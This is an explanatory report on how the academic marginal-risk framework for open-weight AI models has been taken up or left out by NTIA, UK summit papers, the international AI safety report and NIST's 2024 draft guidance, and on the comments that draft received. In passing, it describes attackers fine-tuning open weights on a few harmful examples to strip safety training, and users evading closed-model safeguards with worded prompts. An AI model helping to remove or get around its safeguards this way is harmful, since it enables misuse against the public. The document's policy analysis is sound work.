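# Marginal-risk reasoning about open-weight AI models in NIST, UK, EU and international guidance

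## The academic framework and the choices it left to governments

Marginal risk is the risk that an AI model, or its release, adds beyond a stated baseline, such as what people can already do with web search or existing models. The idea comes up mostly in arguments about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Some of these models could help people run scams, break into computers or, at the extreme, build weapons. Open-weight models also help researchers, small companies and public bodies that could not train their own. A government deciding whether to restrict these models wants to know how much harm a release would add, and the answer depends heavily on the baseline.

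In February 2024, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, set out the academic version of marginal risk and proposed six steps for assessing it. The US telecommunications agency NTIA used this approach in a report on open weights that July. The US standards institute NIST cited the paper in its second draft guidance of January 2025. NIST, the International AI Safety Report, and UK and EU officials have all since dealt with the same problem, sometimes without using the term "marginal risk".

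### What an open release hands over

Weights are the numbers in a model that determine its output for a given input. Training sets their values by running the model on a very large number of examples. NTIA explains in the *Background* chapter of its report that a developer can keep the weights to itself and let people use the model through a web page or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests). Or it can publish the weights, which lets anyone with enough hardware run the model without the developer's involvement.

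People often call such models "open source", but most are only open-weight. Their developers usually withhold the training data and the training pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Withholding these makes little difference for misuse, since the weights are enough. Kapoor and colleagues count a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the licence forbids certain uses.

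Someone who has the weights can fine-tune them, which means training the model further on new data. They can also compress the model, cut parts out of it or merge it with another one. All of this usually costs far less than training a model from scratch, and it is how a hospital or a small language community adapts a general model to its needs. It is also how an attacker removes the safeguards. According to Tse and colleagues, a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training, and the attacker can get the model itself to write those examples. One skilled team can then republish the stripped version for people with no skill at all. (The largest models still take a lot of compute and expertise to serve and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect this risk to sit mainly with well-resourced actors at the frontier.)

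A developer cannot recall weights once people have copied them. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take the file down, but anyone with a copy can still share it. The French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer protocol that no single party controls. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023 even though Meta had restricted access to it. The developer also cannot see how people use the model, because by default it receives none of their requests. NTIA adds the small qualification that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal measures such as takedown requests would work.

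Users also get around the safeguards on closed models with carefully worded prompts, and some developers sell fine-tuning access that customers can use to weaken the safety training. But a developer can patch a closed model, block an account or withdraw the model. It can also publish the weights later, though it cannot then recall them. Developers can also choose intermediate options, such as releasing a model in stages. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

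### The six steps

Kapoor and his 24 co-authors thought that people in the open-weights debate misunderstood each other because they made different comparisons without stating them. For example, an open language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information is on the public internet. An analyst who considers only the model's output will reach a very different conclusion about the risk from one who also checks what a search engine returns.

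They defined marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk to society from intentional misuse, beyond closed models or pre-existing technologies such as web search. Their method adapts threat modelling, a standard practice in computer security, and the analyst applies it to one kind of misuse at a time:

1. **Threat identification.** Name the misuse, describe how someone would carry it out, and say who that someone is. A lone hacker and a state agency have different resources and will use different methods.
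2. **Existing risk.** Establish how much of this harm occurs, or could occur, without open models.
3. **Existing defences.** List what already stands in the way, such as spam filters against phishing emails or laws against distributing abuse material.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Show what open models add, given the risk and the defences already there. A model that repeats what Wikipedia says adds little. One that overwhelms the police units dealing with a crime adds a lot.
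5. **Ease of defending.** Ask how defences could adapt, including with help from the same models.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the conclusion depends on, such as forecasts of how capable or how cheap models will become.

One of the paper's two cases was automated vulnerability detection, in which software searches other software for security flaws. Attackers had such tools long before language models, such as the free tool Metasploit, and defenders use the same tools to find and patch flaws first. The authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models for this. A closed model did not look clearly safer either, because searching for flaws is ordinary security work and a provider would struggle to tell an attacker from a defender. The authors judged the marginal risk to be low.

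The other case was sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. Here too the existing risk was high: people had used Photoshop for years, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women with older techniques. Open image models added to this risk because users could fine-tune them on a specific person, non-experts could then use the result, and many of the models ran on a phone or laptop, where no provider's guardrails applied. The paper found clear, documented harm and judged the marginal risk considerable, which shows that a high existing risk doesn't by itself make the marginal risk low.

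Both verdicts apply to the models of early 2024. The low-risk verdict for vulnerability detection also depends on two stated assumptions: that defenders will keep better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence won't change dramatically as models improve. Anyone applying this verdict to a much stronger model has to check those assumptions again.

Kapoor and colleagues then used the six steps to grade seven earlier studies, on subjects from spear-phishing to bioweapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. They said the six studies were not necessarily wrong, but that none was enough on its own to demonstrate added risk. This leaves open whether the risk is low. Replying to a critic on the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they explained that by "marginal" they meant risk compared with other technology and were not claiming that the risk was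 low, though the word means "slight" in everyday English. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still did not compare models systematically with existing tools.

The paper does not offer its six steps as a rule for deciding on releases. The method cannot weigh added risk against added benefit or account for unforeseen dangers. It covers only intentional misuse, not accidents, and the paper explicitly sets aside scenarios in which AI systems take over. Its advice to policymakers leans towards waiting. It recommends that governments fund independent research and consider further intervention once the uncertainty has shrunk, if the marginal risk turns out to be significant. It also calls for a good justification before governments impose rules with heavy compliance costs on open developers.

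### NTIA's version

NTIA brought the idea into US policy. Executive Order 14110 had called for a report on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights, the order's term for large general models that could perform well at tasks posing serious security risks. Public commenters, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and some of the Kapoor paper's co-authors, generally favoured a marginal analysis. NTIA defined marginal risks and benefits as those that widely available weights add compared with non-open foundation models or other technologies. A risk or benefit counts only if it is greater for open models of this class than for closed ones, is greater than for smaller models and non-AI tools such as search engines, and comes from future releases, beyond what the weights already in circulation contribute. NTIA also cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make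 it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, a caveat that later users of the idea have sometimes dropped. In the chapter *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, it concluded that the government should not restrict the weights "at this time", but should collect and evaluate evidence, be ready to act, and keep the option of restricting some classes of weights later.

### One release, three answers

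The marginal risk of releasing a new model depends heavily on the baseline, such as the chance that a certain kind of attack would happen in a given year without the release.

| Situation (invented figures) | Yearly chance of the attack | What the open release adds to it |
|---|---|---|
| People have web search only | 1.0% | 0.4 percentage points |
| People also have existing models | 1.3% | 0.1 percentage points |
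| The developer releases the new model closed | 1.32% | 0.08 percentage points |
| The developer releases the new model open | 1.4% | – |

The added risk is the risk after the open release minus the risk under the baseline. The total risk after release is 1.4% in every row, but the added risk is 0.4, 0.1 or 0.08 percentage points depending on which baseline the analyst subtracts, so the largest figure is five times the smallest. A regulator who tolerated additions of up to 0.2 percentage points would block the release under the web-search baseline and allow it under either of the others.

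Calculation can't determine which row is right, because each uses a different counterfactual, or assumption about what would have happened otherwise. The web-search row measures how much AI in general has added to the danger. The existing-models row measures what this particular model adds. The closed-release row measures the effect of publishing the weights, which is the decision a rule on open weights would govern. On a plain reading, NTIA's three conditions require a risk to exceed all of these baselines at once, which would leave only the 0.08 points.

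Measuring an open release against a closed one makes the open release look better when the closed alternative is worse. Suppose the closed version has poor safeguards and would raise the yearly chance to 1.38% instead of 1.32%. The open release then adds only 0.02 percentage points, although nothing about it has changed. Kapoor and colleagues saw a benefit in this comparison, since analysts have to examine closed safeguards instead of taking them on trust. But a low marginal figure can result from either a bad closed alternative or a safe open model.

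### What to ask of a government document

The example suggests four things to check in any government text on open weights: the baseline it uses, who must produce the evidence, whether it counts benefits, and whether anything limits the total risk.

Texts that refer to marginal risk often leave the baseline vague. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, reviews AI companies' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about whether they compare a model with a world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a fixed historical baseline gives a clear benchmark but could hold a developer back while less careful rivals go ahead. A moving baseline avoids that problem but allows what the Forum calls "risk creep".

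Comparing a model with a rival's also relies on several assumptions. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues examine the claim that a company can weaken its safeguards without causing harm once a similar model with weaker ones is on the market. For misuse, this is true only if attackers know about the other model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using the two together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Accidental harms, such as those from bad medical advice, probably grow with the number of users, whatever rivals do.

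Deciding what evidence to require is harder for open weights than for most products because release is permanent. NTIA conceded that research on existing models reveals relatively little about future ones, and that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after a model is out. If the government has to prove added risk before it can act, the default in practice is release. Requiring developers to show that the added risk is small makes delay the default, and some of the benefits of open models are lost in the meantime. Kapoor and colleagues lean towards putting the burden of proof on the government.

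Leaving the proof to developers also causes problems when nobody checks it. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI found that the larger one scored only 1.2 percentage points below its frontier closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026). Other developers' open models did about as well, and OpenAI concluded that its models posed no substantially greater danger than those already available. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that the company made this judgement under its own framework, against a changing baseline and without outside oversight. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

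Benefits can change the decision even when everyone accepts the same risk figure. In the invented example, a risk-only test covers just the 0.08 points, while a test like NTIA's also covers benefits that open weights offer and a closed release would not, such as local use with confidential data or independent safety research. An analyst who measures risk against existing models should measure benefits against them too. If a nearly identical open model is already available, another adds little of either.

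The remaining issue is total risk, which can keep growing even if every release passes a marginal-risk test. Suppose each new open model adds 0.1 points to the risk from earlier models. Each passes the 0.2-point test, but after seven releases the yearly chance of attack has risen from 1.3% to 2.0%, double the web-search figure. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 made the same point when it called for a stable threshold of tolerable risk before anyone relies on marginal comparisons. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* goes further, comparing the reasoning to that of a careless virus laboratory that excuses itself because another laboratory is just as careless. A commenter on the post gave a deliberately extreme example with made-up odds, in which two reckless developers create an 86.4% chance of catastrophe and a third raises it to 89.28%. The third can then say that it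 added less than three points.

A cap on total risk would close this gap, but someone would have to estimate the total first. Williams and colleagues criticize how companies use competitor baselines, but they still think marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are so rare and so dependent on circumstances that there is little data for estimating their absolute probability.

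## UK statements and the interim international report, 2023 to mid-2024

The UK government wrote about open models several months before the Kapoor paper appeared. In autumn 2023 it published background papers for the first international AI Safety Summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park that November. In those papers it compared AI in general with web search, but on open release it argued mainly that nobody can take the weights back. The comparison with web search and the argument about open release stayed largely separate in the official British texts of early 2024 and in the international report that the UK helped to set up.

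### The summit papers of autumn 2023

The UK government's October 2023 discussion paper *Frontier AI* is about general-purpose models that match or exceed the best ones of the time. The government presented it as background for the summit rather than as policy. Its outside reviewers included Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the Kapoor paper, and Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired the international report.

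In a passage on the difficulty of tracking how people use a model, the government wrote that open release leaves the model "permanently available" for anyone to copy, adapt and use as they like, whereas API access "is reversible" and lets the developer monitor how customers use the model. It added that removing safety features by fine-tuning was fairly cheap, that users often disregard licence terms, and that private use would probably go undetected. This is an argument from irreversibility. It concerns what a developer could still do if something went wrong, and it applies regardless of how much danger the model adds, if any.

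In the passage, the government also called open release "essential for innovation" and for wider research, including safety research, but did not try to weigh these benefits against the danger of misuse.

The government did mention several weaknesses of closed release. Researchers had used answers from GPT-3.5, a closed OpenAI model, to train an openly released model called Alpaca, which lacked GPT-3.5's safety features. Using a model through an API also takes less skill and hardware than running it oneself, which may make misuse easier. And someone who stole the weights from a developer with poor security could run the model unobserved. In a marginal analysis, these weaknesses would raise the baseline risk of closed release, but the government did not take that step.

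The paper came much closer to marginal reasoning in its pages on biology. It said it was unclear whether frontier models gave people any capability beyond "existing tools such as web search", because studies "do not yet control for this". A study that did would compare people using web search alone with people using web search plus the model. The paper made a similar comparison for false and misleading content, saying that many of the harms would not be new, though AI might speed up existing trends. But these comparisons cover frontier AI as a whole, whether a company sells access to the model or gives the weights away. The term "marginal risk" does not appear in the body of the paper.

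The UK government annex *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023) forecast that open-source models "will almost certainly improve behind the Frontier". This matters a lot for any test that uses existing models as its baseline. If open models keep improving a step behind the leaders, a release that would add considerable risk this year may add very little in two years, when similar models are already available. Someone concerned that open releases are permanent could draw the opposite conclusion, because none of those similar models could be withdrawn either.

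Another summit paper, on safety practices for AI companies, did compare releasing a model through an API with releasing it publicly. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, *UK Department for Science Innovation Technology publishes paper on emerging processes*, the government said that an API gives a developer "significantly more affordances to address misuse", such as filtering content. But the government had also written in the discussion paper that simple tricks were often enough to get round the safeguards on existing models. The difference in actual harm between the two kinds of release could therefore be much smaller than the difference in available controls, and nobody had measured it.

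At the summit, one roundtable's topics included sudden jumps in capability and their implications for open-source development. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* record the view that models can connect to other systems in so many ways that it is "hard to anticipate the potential outcomes before release". This unpredictability strengthens the argument from permanence, because the developer of a closed model can at least respond to unexpected outcomes after release. It also complicates marginal-risk assessment, which requires estimating the added harm in advance.

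*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out the cautious position more fully. It argued that the risks of some models may be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits of open-sourcing them, and that developers should not open-source them in such cases, "at least not initially". The paper also looked for other ways to achieve the goals of open-sourcing. This applies counterfactual reasoning to benefits as well as risks, since publishing the weights gains less if outside researchers can get the access they need under controlled conditions.

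### Parliament and the regulation response, February 2024

Two official texts came out in the first week of February 2024, the same month as the Kapoor paper. The first was the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), which followed an inquiry begun in July 2023. The committee thought the government had focused on too narrow an idea of AI safety. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the committee wanted more attention to opportunities and to near-term security and social risks, and warned that the UK could otherwise become dependent on foreign technology firms. It also called the danger of regulatory capture "real and growing".

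Computer Weekly reports that the committee asked the government to assess closely the benefits and risks of open models "over closed models", which is the comparison that matters for a rule on model weights. The committee credited open models with "greater access and competition" but saw a possible problem in their uncontrollable spread.

Some days later the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, told a conference on open technology that the government must not take sides between open and closed AI. Computing's *'Open source must be part of AI future', Lords committee* quotes her calling open source "a key part of what UK businesses need to compete and thrive". Such neutrality is difficult because some duties, such as monitoring users or withdrawing a faulty model, would be easy for a closed provider to meet but nearly impossible for a developer who has published weights. Exempting open developers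 from those duties would favour them.

The government's reply to the committee led to a public argument that spring, mostly about other things. The UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*, a notice of 2 May 2024, calls for more action on copyright and market competition. In a letter to the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, Stowell called the government's work on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating" and accused it of "avoiding taking sides on a contentious topic". (She had asked it to avoid taking sides on open source, so her objection was clearly not to neutrality as such.)

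The second February text, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), carried more weight for policy. Published on 6 February 2024, it responded to the consultation on a March 2023 proposal to leave AI mostly to existing regulators. The government wrote that open release "has, overall, been beneficial for innovation, transparency, and accountability", as quoted in the law firm Steptoe's *UK articulates pro innovation approach to AI*. It also noted "an emerging consensus" on exploring capability tests and risk assessment before deployment for the most powerful systems, including those that developers might release openly. It promised further talks with experts during 2024 but announced no new regulatory measures.

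The first of these statements weighs benefits without a baseline. It is also a judgement about the past, and the open models available by early 2024 were much weaker than those the government was worried about. The overall benefit of open release so far is decent evidence that releasing another model of similar strength would also be beneficial. It is much weaker evidence about a model with a dangerous capability that no earlier open model had.

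The second statement follows from permanence, because a developer that can't withdraw a model should find out what it can do before releasing it. Cooley's *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation*, another law firm's summary, explains that test results could affect which deployment options are available and what precautions a developer must take before release. On paper, that would constrain developers. But a capability test doesn't measure marginal risk without a baseline for comparison, and the government's two statements don't provide one.

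Cooley also points to the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, which saw advantages in a lasting mix of open and closed models in its first review of the market. These advantages come from having some good open models available, so they are little help in deciding whether any particular model should be open.

### The interim report of May 2024

Governments at Bletchley had also agreed to support a shared scientific report on AI risks. The first version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024 for the next summit, in Seoul. Seventy-five experts contributed, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The UK government's AI Safety Institute, which later tested open models, provided the secretariat, but the writers had full discretion over the content.

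Rishi Bommasani, who was in the interim report's writing group, had co-written the Kapoor paper on marginal risk, as had two of the senior advisers, Percy Liang and Arvind Narayanan. Nevertheless, the interim report barely discusses open release. In a short passage on how developers deploy models, it defines "open-source" release as making the entire system available, including all the model's parameters, and gives Meta's Llama 3 as an example. It says that scientists are still discussing the "advantages and disadvantages" of open release for reducing risk, and states that it will not discuss them in detail. It does not explain who holds which view or why, and the only references in the passage are for the example models.

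The project's remit explains part of this. The interim report did not aim to assess the benefits of AI comprehensively, and it took no position on which policies were appropriate. A proper case for and against open release has to assess the benefits and soon leads to taking a position on policy.

The interim report contains some of the material for such a case in its chapter on how to study AI systems. It notes that researchers used to benefit from open models, methods and data, and that companies increasingly keep their best systems private. Without the weights, outsiders find it harder to attack a model to find its faults, study its internal workings or fine-tune it. The report then describes ways to give outsiders this access without publishing the weights, such as letting auditors work with the full model in a secure environment designed to prevent leaks. If these arrangements worked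 well, the research benefit of an open release would shrink. In 2024 they were mostly proposals, so the benefit was still substantial.

The interim report uses marginal-risk reasoning, most explicitly on biology, although the term "marginal risk" does not appear in its executive summary or its passages on open-source release and biological misuse. It describes "uplift studies", which test how much better people do at a potentially harmful task with an AI system than without one. For biology, the baseline is the internet. The report found no clear evidence that current systems helped malicious actors obtain pathogens any better than the internet did, but it drew on few studies, and their results were mixed.

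They were also fairly frank about how weak this evidence was. The existing studies had looked at access to information, not practical laboratory work, where would-be attackers have historically needed specialised skill. The writers doubted that statistical significance was a good measure of a model's risk, because a small study can easily miss a real effect and a large one can detect an effect too small to matter. They added that it is hard to say how much extra access to information would be dangerous. So "no clear evidence of uplift" mostly reflected the limits of the studies, and was not a finding that the uplift was small.

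The interim report makes looser comparisons elsewhere. On disinformation, it cites research suggesting that crude edits made without general-purpose AI might do as much harm as sophisticated deepfakes. It also cites the view of some experts that distributing fake content is harder than producing it, and if so, a better generator adds little. On hacking, it reports no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated tasks in a way that would tip the balance towards attackers. These comparisons address the questions that Kapoor and colleagues ask about existing risk and existing defences. As in the British paper of 2023, however, the subject is general-purpose AI, and the report does not assess how much of the added risk comes from publishing the weights.

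The report also attributes much of the disagreement about future risks to different expectations about how fast capabilities will grow, what society will do to limit the risks, and how well that will work. Two people can therefore agree on every uplift result and still disagree about a release, because one expects defences to adapt in time and the other doesn't. Eight months later, the *International AI Safety Report* said the consensus on marginal risk had formed "since the Interim Report".

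### Where this left a decision in the summer of 2024

By mid-2024, the government had accepted that open release was permanent and had real benefits. It wanted developers of the most powerful models to consider testing them before release. The interim report had added a sensible baseline for biological risk. But officials could not have used the government's statements or the report to decide what to do in a difficult case.

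Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a new model. In tests, novices plan a dangerous experiment noticeably better with the model than with the internet alone, but an open model that is already available gives them most of the same help. The new model therefore provides uplift by the interim report's measure of biological risk but adds little compared with existing models. The permanence argument in the 2023 discussion paper supports waiting, while the government's statement that open release had been beneficial overall supports going ahead. An official could defend any of these answers from a published text.

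More testing would not have settled which baseline to use. The official would also have needed to know how large an uplift was too large, and the interim report said only that such a threshold was hard to set.

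## NIST's first draft and the comments on it, July to September 2024

On 26 July 2024, four days before NTIA published its report on open weights, the US AI Safety Institute released a first draft of guidance for developers, with public comments due by 9 September. The institute is part of the standards agency NIST, which, like NTIA, belongs to the US Commerce Department. Several groups complained that NIST had ignored marginal risk, although NTIA had used the concept. NIST's draft does not use the term, but it contains much of the reasoning.

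### What NIST published

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2024) is a set of voluntary guidelines. Executive Order 14110 had told the Commerce Department to help developers with red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. NIST went well beyond testing and set seven objectives, covering the period from before a model is trained until after it is deployed. The company should anticipate misuse, plan for it, prevent theft of the model, measure the risk, deploy only when the risk is under control, respond to misuse, and tell the public how it did all this. For each objective, NIST suggests practices and documents that would show a company had followed them.

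The draft covers only deliberate misuse, such as building weapons, attacking computers, or making sexual images of children or of real people without their consent. It leaves out accidents, bias and fabricated output. NIST addressed the draft mainly to the company that first develops a model, since that company has the most influence over how others get access. NIST let each company choose its own limit on risk, called its "risk tolerance," and said the company should stay within it.

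### Where the draft compares

Under Practice 1.1, a company lists threat profiles, each naming an attacker, a model capability and the malicious task the attacker would use it for. Under Practice 1.2, it estimates how much the model would help that attacker work more cheaply, more effectively or on a larger scale "compared to alternative resources that are available to that actor". NIST gives other machine learning models and digital tools as examples, and cites the Kapoor paper on marginal risk.

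This is marginal-risk reasoning, though it isn't called that. The baseline is what a particular attacker could use instead, so the same model can pose different marginal risks depending on the attacker. A state laboratory with its own specialists may gain almost nothing from a model that helps a novice a lot. The company should also consider whether something outside the model would stop the harm, however easy the model makes the attempt. Kapoor and colleagues address the same question in their step on existing defences.

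In a separate section on measurement difficulties, NIST warned that a model that shows a dangerous capability in a test may pose little danger in practice, because an attack can also require equipment, a way to distribute a weapon, or complicated physical work. It added that attackers may already have tools that suit them better than an AI model, and that controls on hazardous materials may matter much more than anything a developer does. NIST also cited the Kapoor paper in this section.

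The draft also uses comparisons to avoid expensive testing. Under Practice 4.1, a company can compare its new model with a "proxy model", an existing model whose misuse risks it already knows. If the two perform similarly across a broad range of tests, the results for the proxy may be good enough to assess the new model. This doesn't measure added risk, and it can even lead to the opposite conclusion from a marginal analysis. Suppose the proxy is an open model that gives real help with cyberattacks, and the new model performs just like it. The comparison would show that the new model is dangerous too, but a marginal analysis would find that releasing it adds little risk because attackers can already download the proxy.

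### What the draft means for open weights

Under Objective 5 of NIST's draft, a company should increase access to a model, whether by opening an API or publishing the weights, only when it has managed the misuse risk adequately and brought it at least within its own tolerance. Otherwise it should change, delay or cancel the deployment. NIST also suggested leaving a margin of safety, wider for risks that are more severe or less certain. It did not tell companies to keep their weights private.

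Under Practice 2.1, the company sets the tolerance as a threshold of unacceptable risk for each threat profile, using the impact assessments from Practice 1.2. The company should account for how far the model lowers the cost of the malicious task or raises the number of people who could carry it out. It should also weigh potential benefits against the misuse risks, and revise the thresholds if, for instance, it now expects larger benefits.

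Most of Objective 3, on theft, does not apply to a company that can safely publish its model's weights. NIST limited the objective to cases where preventing theft is necessary to manage misuse risk, and the strictest rule concerns models that rely on confidentiality, which such a company does not need. (It may still need to protect the weights while it finishes testing.) NIST did not explain this, and several readers concluded that it regarded publication as a failure of security.

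NIST made specific allowances for open weights under Objective 6. It said developers of closed models should monitor use and be able to restrict access. Where people can run a model independently, it said the developer should look for other ways to spot patterns of misuse and plan how any incidents will inform its later models. NIST did not specify those other ways.

In an appendix of example safeguards, NIST suggested that developers consider when it is appropriate to publish a model's weights, since they have very little ability to reverse the decision. An accompanying note said that companies should weigh limits on access to weights against the benefits of access, including for safety research. NIST added that such limits work only if the company can prevent theft. In a marginal-risk analysis, the chance of theft counts towards the baseline risk of a closed release.

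### The requests for a marginal-risk standard

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society sent feedback on the draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The think tank TechFreedom was among the harshest critics. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, Jung (2024) wrote that NIST "fails to apply" NTIA's analysis of marginal risks and benefits, and that the two agencies had taken "irreconcilable positions" on open models. He objected most to the practices under Objective 5, which he called "flatly hostile" to open models because they direct companies to reduce risk before release without weighing it against the benefits of release. He also pointed out that developers of open models can't carry out several of the example safeguards, such as rolling a model back to an earlier version.

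Jung preferred that NIST write separate documents for open and closed models. Failing that, he wanted NIST to mark which practices apply to each kind and to use NTIA's framework to explain the safeguards it recommends for open models.

The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI development, asked NIST to align explicitly with the standard NTIA had used. It objected to a recommendation under Practice 5.2 that developers put safeguards in place, because NIST had not tied this to marginal risk. It also cited the Frontier Model Forum in support, though the Forum had said only that evaluators "in many cases" should consider marginal risk when they mean to measure risk directly. The Alliance accepted that open developers have work to do before release, including red-teaming, safety fine-tuning and writing guides for people who build on the model, but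 it objected to duties that assume developers still control the model after release, such as monitoring use or withdrawing access.

SIIA, a trade association of nearly 400 software and information companies, made a milder request in its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024). It also quoted NTIA on marginal risk, and it asked NIST to fit its recommendations to a model's degree of openness, which runs from fully closed through API access and fine-tuning to published weights, data and code. SIIA thought Objective 5 would be extremely hard for any developer to meet and perhaps impossible for an open one, because people would expect "managing" a risk to mean reducing it to zero. NIST had not asked for that, but it had not defined adequate management either.

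These three commenters used the term marginal risk in different ways. Jung used NTIA's definition, which covers benefits as well as risks. The AI Alliance defined marginal risk only as the risk of a new technology relative to existing ones, and asked for attention to benefits in a separate section. Under that narrower definition, Practice 1.2 already contained the comparison the AI Alliance wanted. SIIA treated the framework mainly as a way to sort models. In a post on the draft, SIIA's Abbate and Lekas suggested using it to distinguish the risks of widely open models from those of more controlled ones.

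In its *Public Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute’s Draft Document*, the Federation of American Scientists also supported marginal analysis but wanted firmer guidance. It criticised NIST for not mentioning the difference between absolute and marginal risk, and recommended the approach of Kapoor and colleagues. It praised NIST for being frank about how far open weights limit a developer's options, and asked for stronger language on halting development when risks become unacceptable. The Federation treated marginal risk as one measurement among several, and did not take it to imply lighter duties.

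### Comments that took another route

In *Comment on NIST/AISI AI 800-1*, Ball (2024) complained that NIST had treated open-source AI as "something of an inconvenient afterthought". Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center but wrote on his own behalf. Of the 14 example safeguards in the appendix, he judged nine fully incompatible with open models and read a tenth as a hint not to release them at all. The remaining four apply before deployment. He did not use the term marginal risk.

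The count is a bit too harsh, because the nine appear to include staged access, which Z.AI later used for GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. Ball also asked for guidance on training methods that make safeguards harder to remove by fine-tuning. NIST had listed such methods in the appendix, but only in a single line and without instructions.

Ball's one counterfactual argument was that powerful open models had been available for as long as the US AI Safety Institute had existed, and that nobody could name a major security incident that would not have happened "but for" open-source AI. But the institute was less than a year old, and his argument was about past models, as was the UK government's favourable verdict on open release that February.

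In a comment with the same title as the draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues took a more cautious view of open release. The five researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also writing in a personal capacity, wanted a developer's duties to depend on the risks and benefits it creates and its ability to comply. They estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models with tens of billions of parameters, few if any of which posed serious risks, so they thought applying every practice to all such models would be excessive. They recommended more extensive duties for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and lighter versions of those duties for models below that threshold.

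They also wanted open models treated differently, but with more caution. They said a developer should consider alternatives and assess risks more extensively before publishing the weights of a highly capable model, and should not publish the weights of a model more capable than all existing ones. This last rule uses existing models as a baseline, as a marginal test might, but it compares capability instead of harm. It would block the open release of a new leading model even if none of its abilities were dangerous. If the best closed model were far ahead of the best open one, the rule would also allow the open release of a model just below the closed leader, which could give attackers a much more capable model to download.

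Schuett and colleagues also doubted that companies could estimate risk well enough to base deployment decisions directly on those estimates. They preferred capability thresholds, which are easier to test, and suggested setting them partly with studies of how much a model helps people. The difficulty of estimating risk also affects a marginal-risk standard, which requires estimates of risk both with and without the release.

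The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, and the research institute Data & Society took a position on benefits close to NTIA's but did not ask for a marginal-risk standard. In their comments, *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, they warned that developers could read the draft as ruling out release whenever they cannot reduce a risk within the model itself, even if the benefits clearly outweigh it. They considered this concern especially important for open weights. But they expected companies to exaggerate benefits to justify their decisions, so they asked NIST to recommend that companies document how they weigh risks, benefits and costs. The draft called only for a record of the resulting thresholds.

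Their other main request was for a wider scope. They argued that people can deliberately misuse models to discriminate, and that harms such as non-consensual sexual imagery fall mostly on particular groups. EPIC, a privacy organisation, also urged NIST to cover bias in the guidance. A marginal-risk analysis limited to the harms NIST chose would miss these problems, whatever baseline it used.

The Center for Data Innovation made four requests in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). It asked for guidelines tailored to both open and closed models, and its other requests concerned context-dependent risks, systems of several AI agents, and incident reporting. The Center, Ball, Schuett and colleagues, and CDT and Data & Society disagreed about how much caution should remain after a marginal-risk comparison, but none of them argued against a marginal-risk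 standard.

### How much of the complaint holds

Jung's charge that NIST failed to apply marginal analysis is true of some parts of the framework and false of others.

| Part of the analysis | What the July 2024 draft contains |
|---|---|
| Who the attacker is and how the attack works | Threat profiles (Practice 1.1) |
| What the attacker could do without the model | Comparison with alternative resources (Practice 1.2) |
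| Defences outside the model | Included in the impact assessment (Practice 1.2) |
| How defenders could use the same model | No specific practice |
| Benefits | Weighed when setting thresholds (Practice 2.1), not mentioned in the release practices |
| Open release against closed release | Compared by access and control (Practice 5.1), not by added harm |
| Duties no stricter than for comparable systems | Safeguards proportionate to the model's own risk (Practice 5.2) |

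Jung conceded that Practices 1.3 and 4.1, which use existing models to estimate what a new one can do, contain "quasi-marginal-risk-analysis". He did not discuss Practice 1.2, which is much closer to NTIA's approach.

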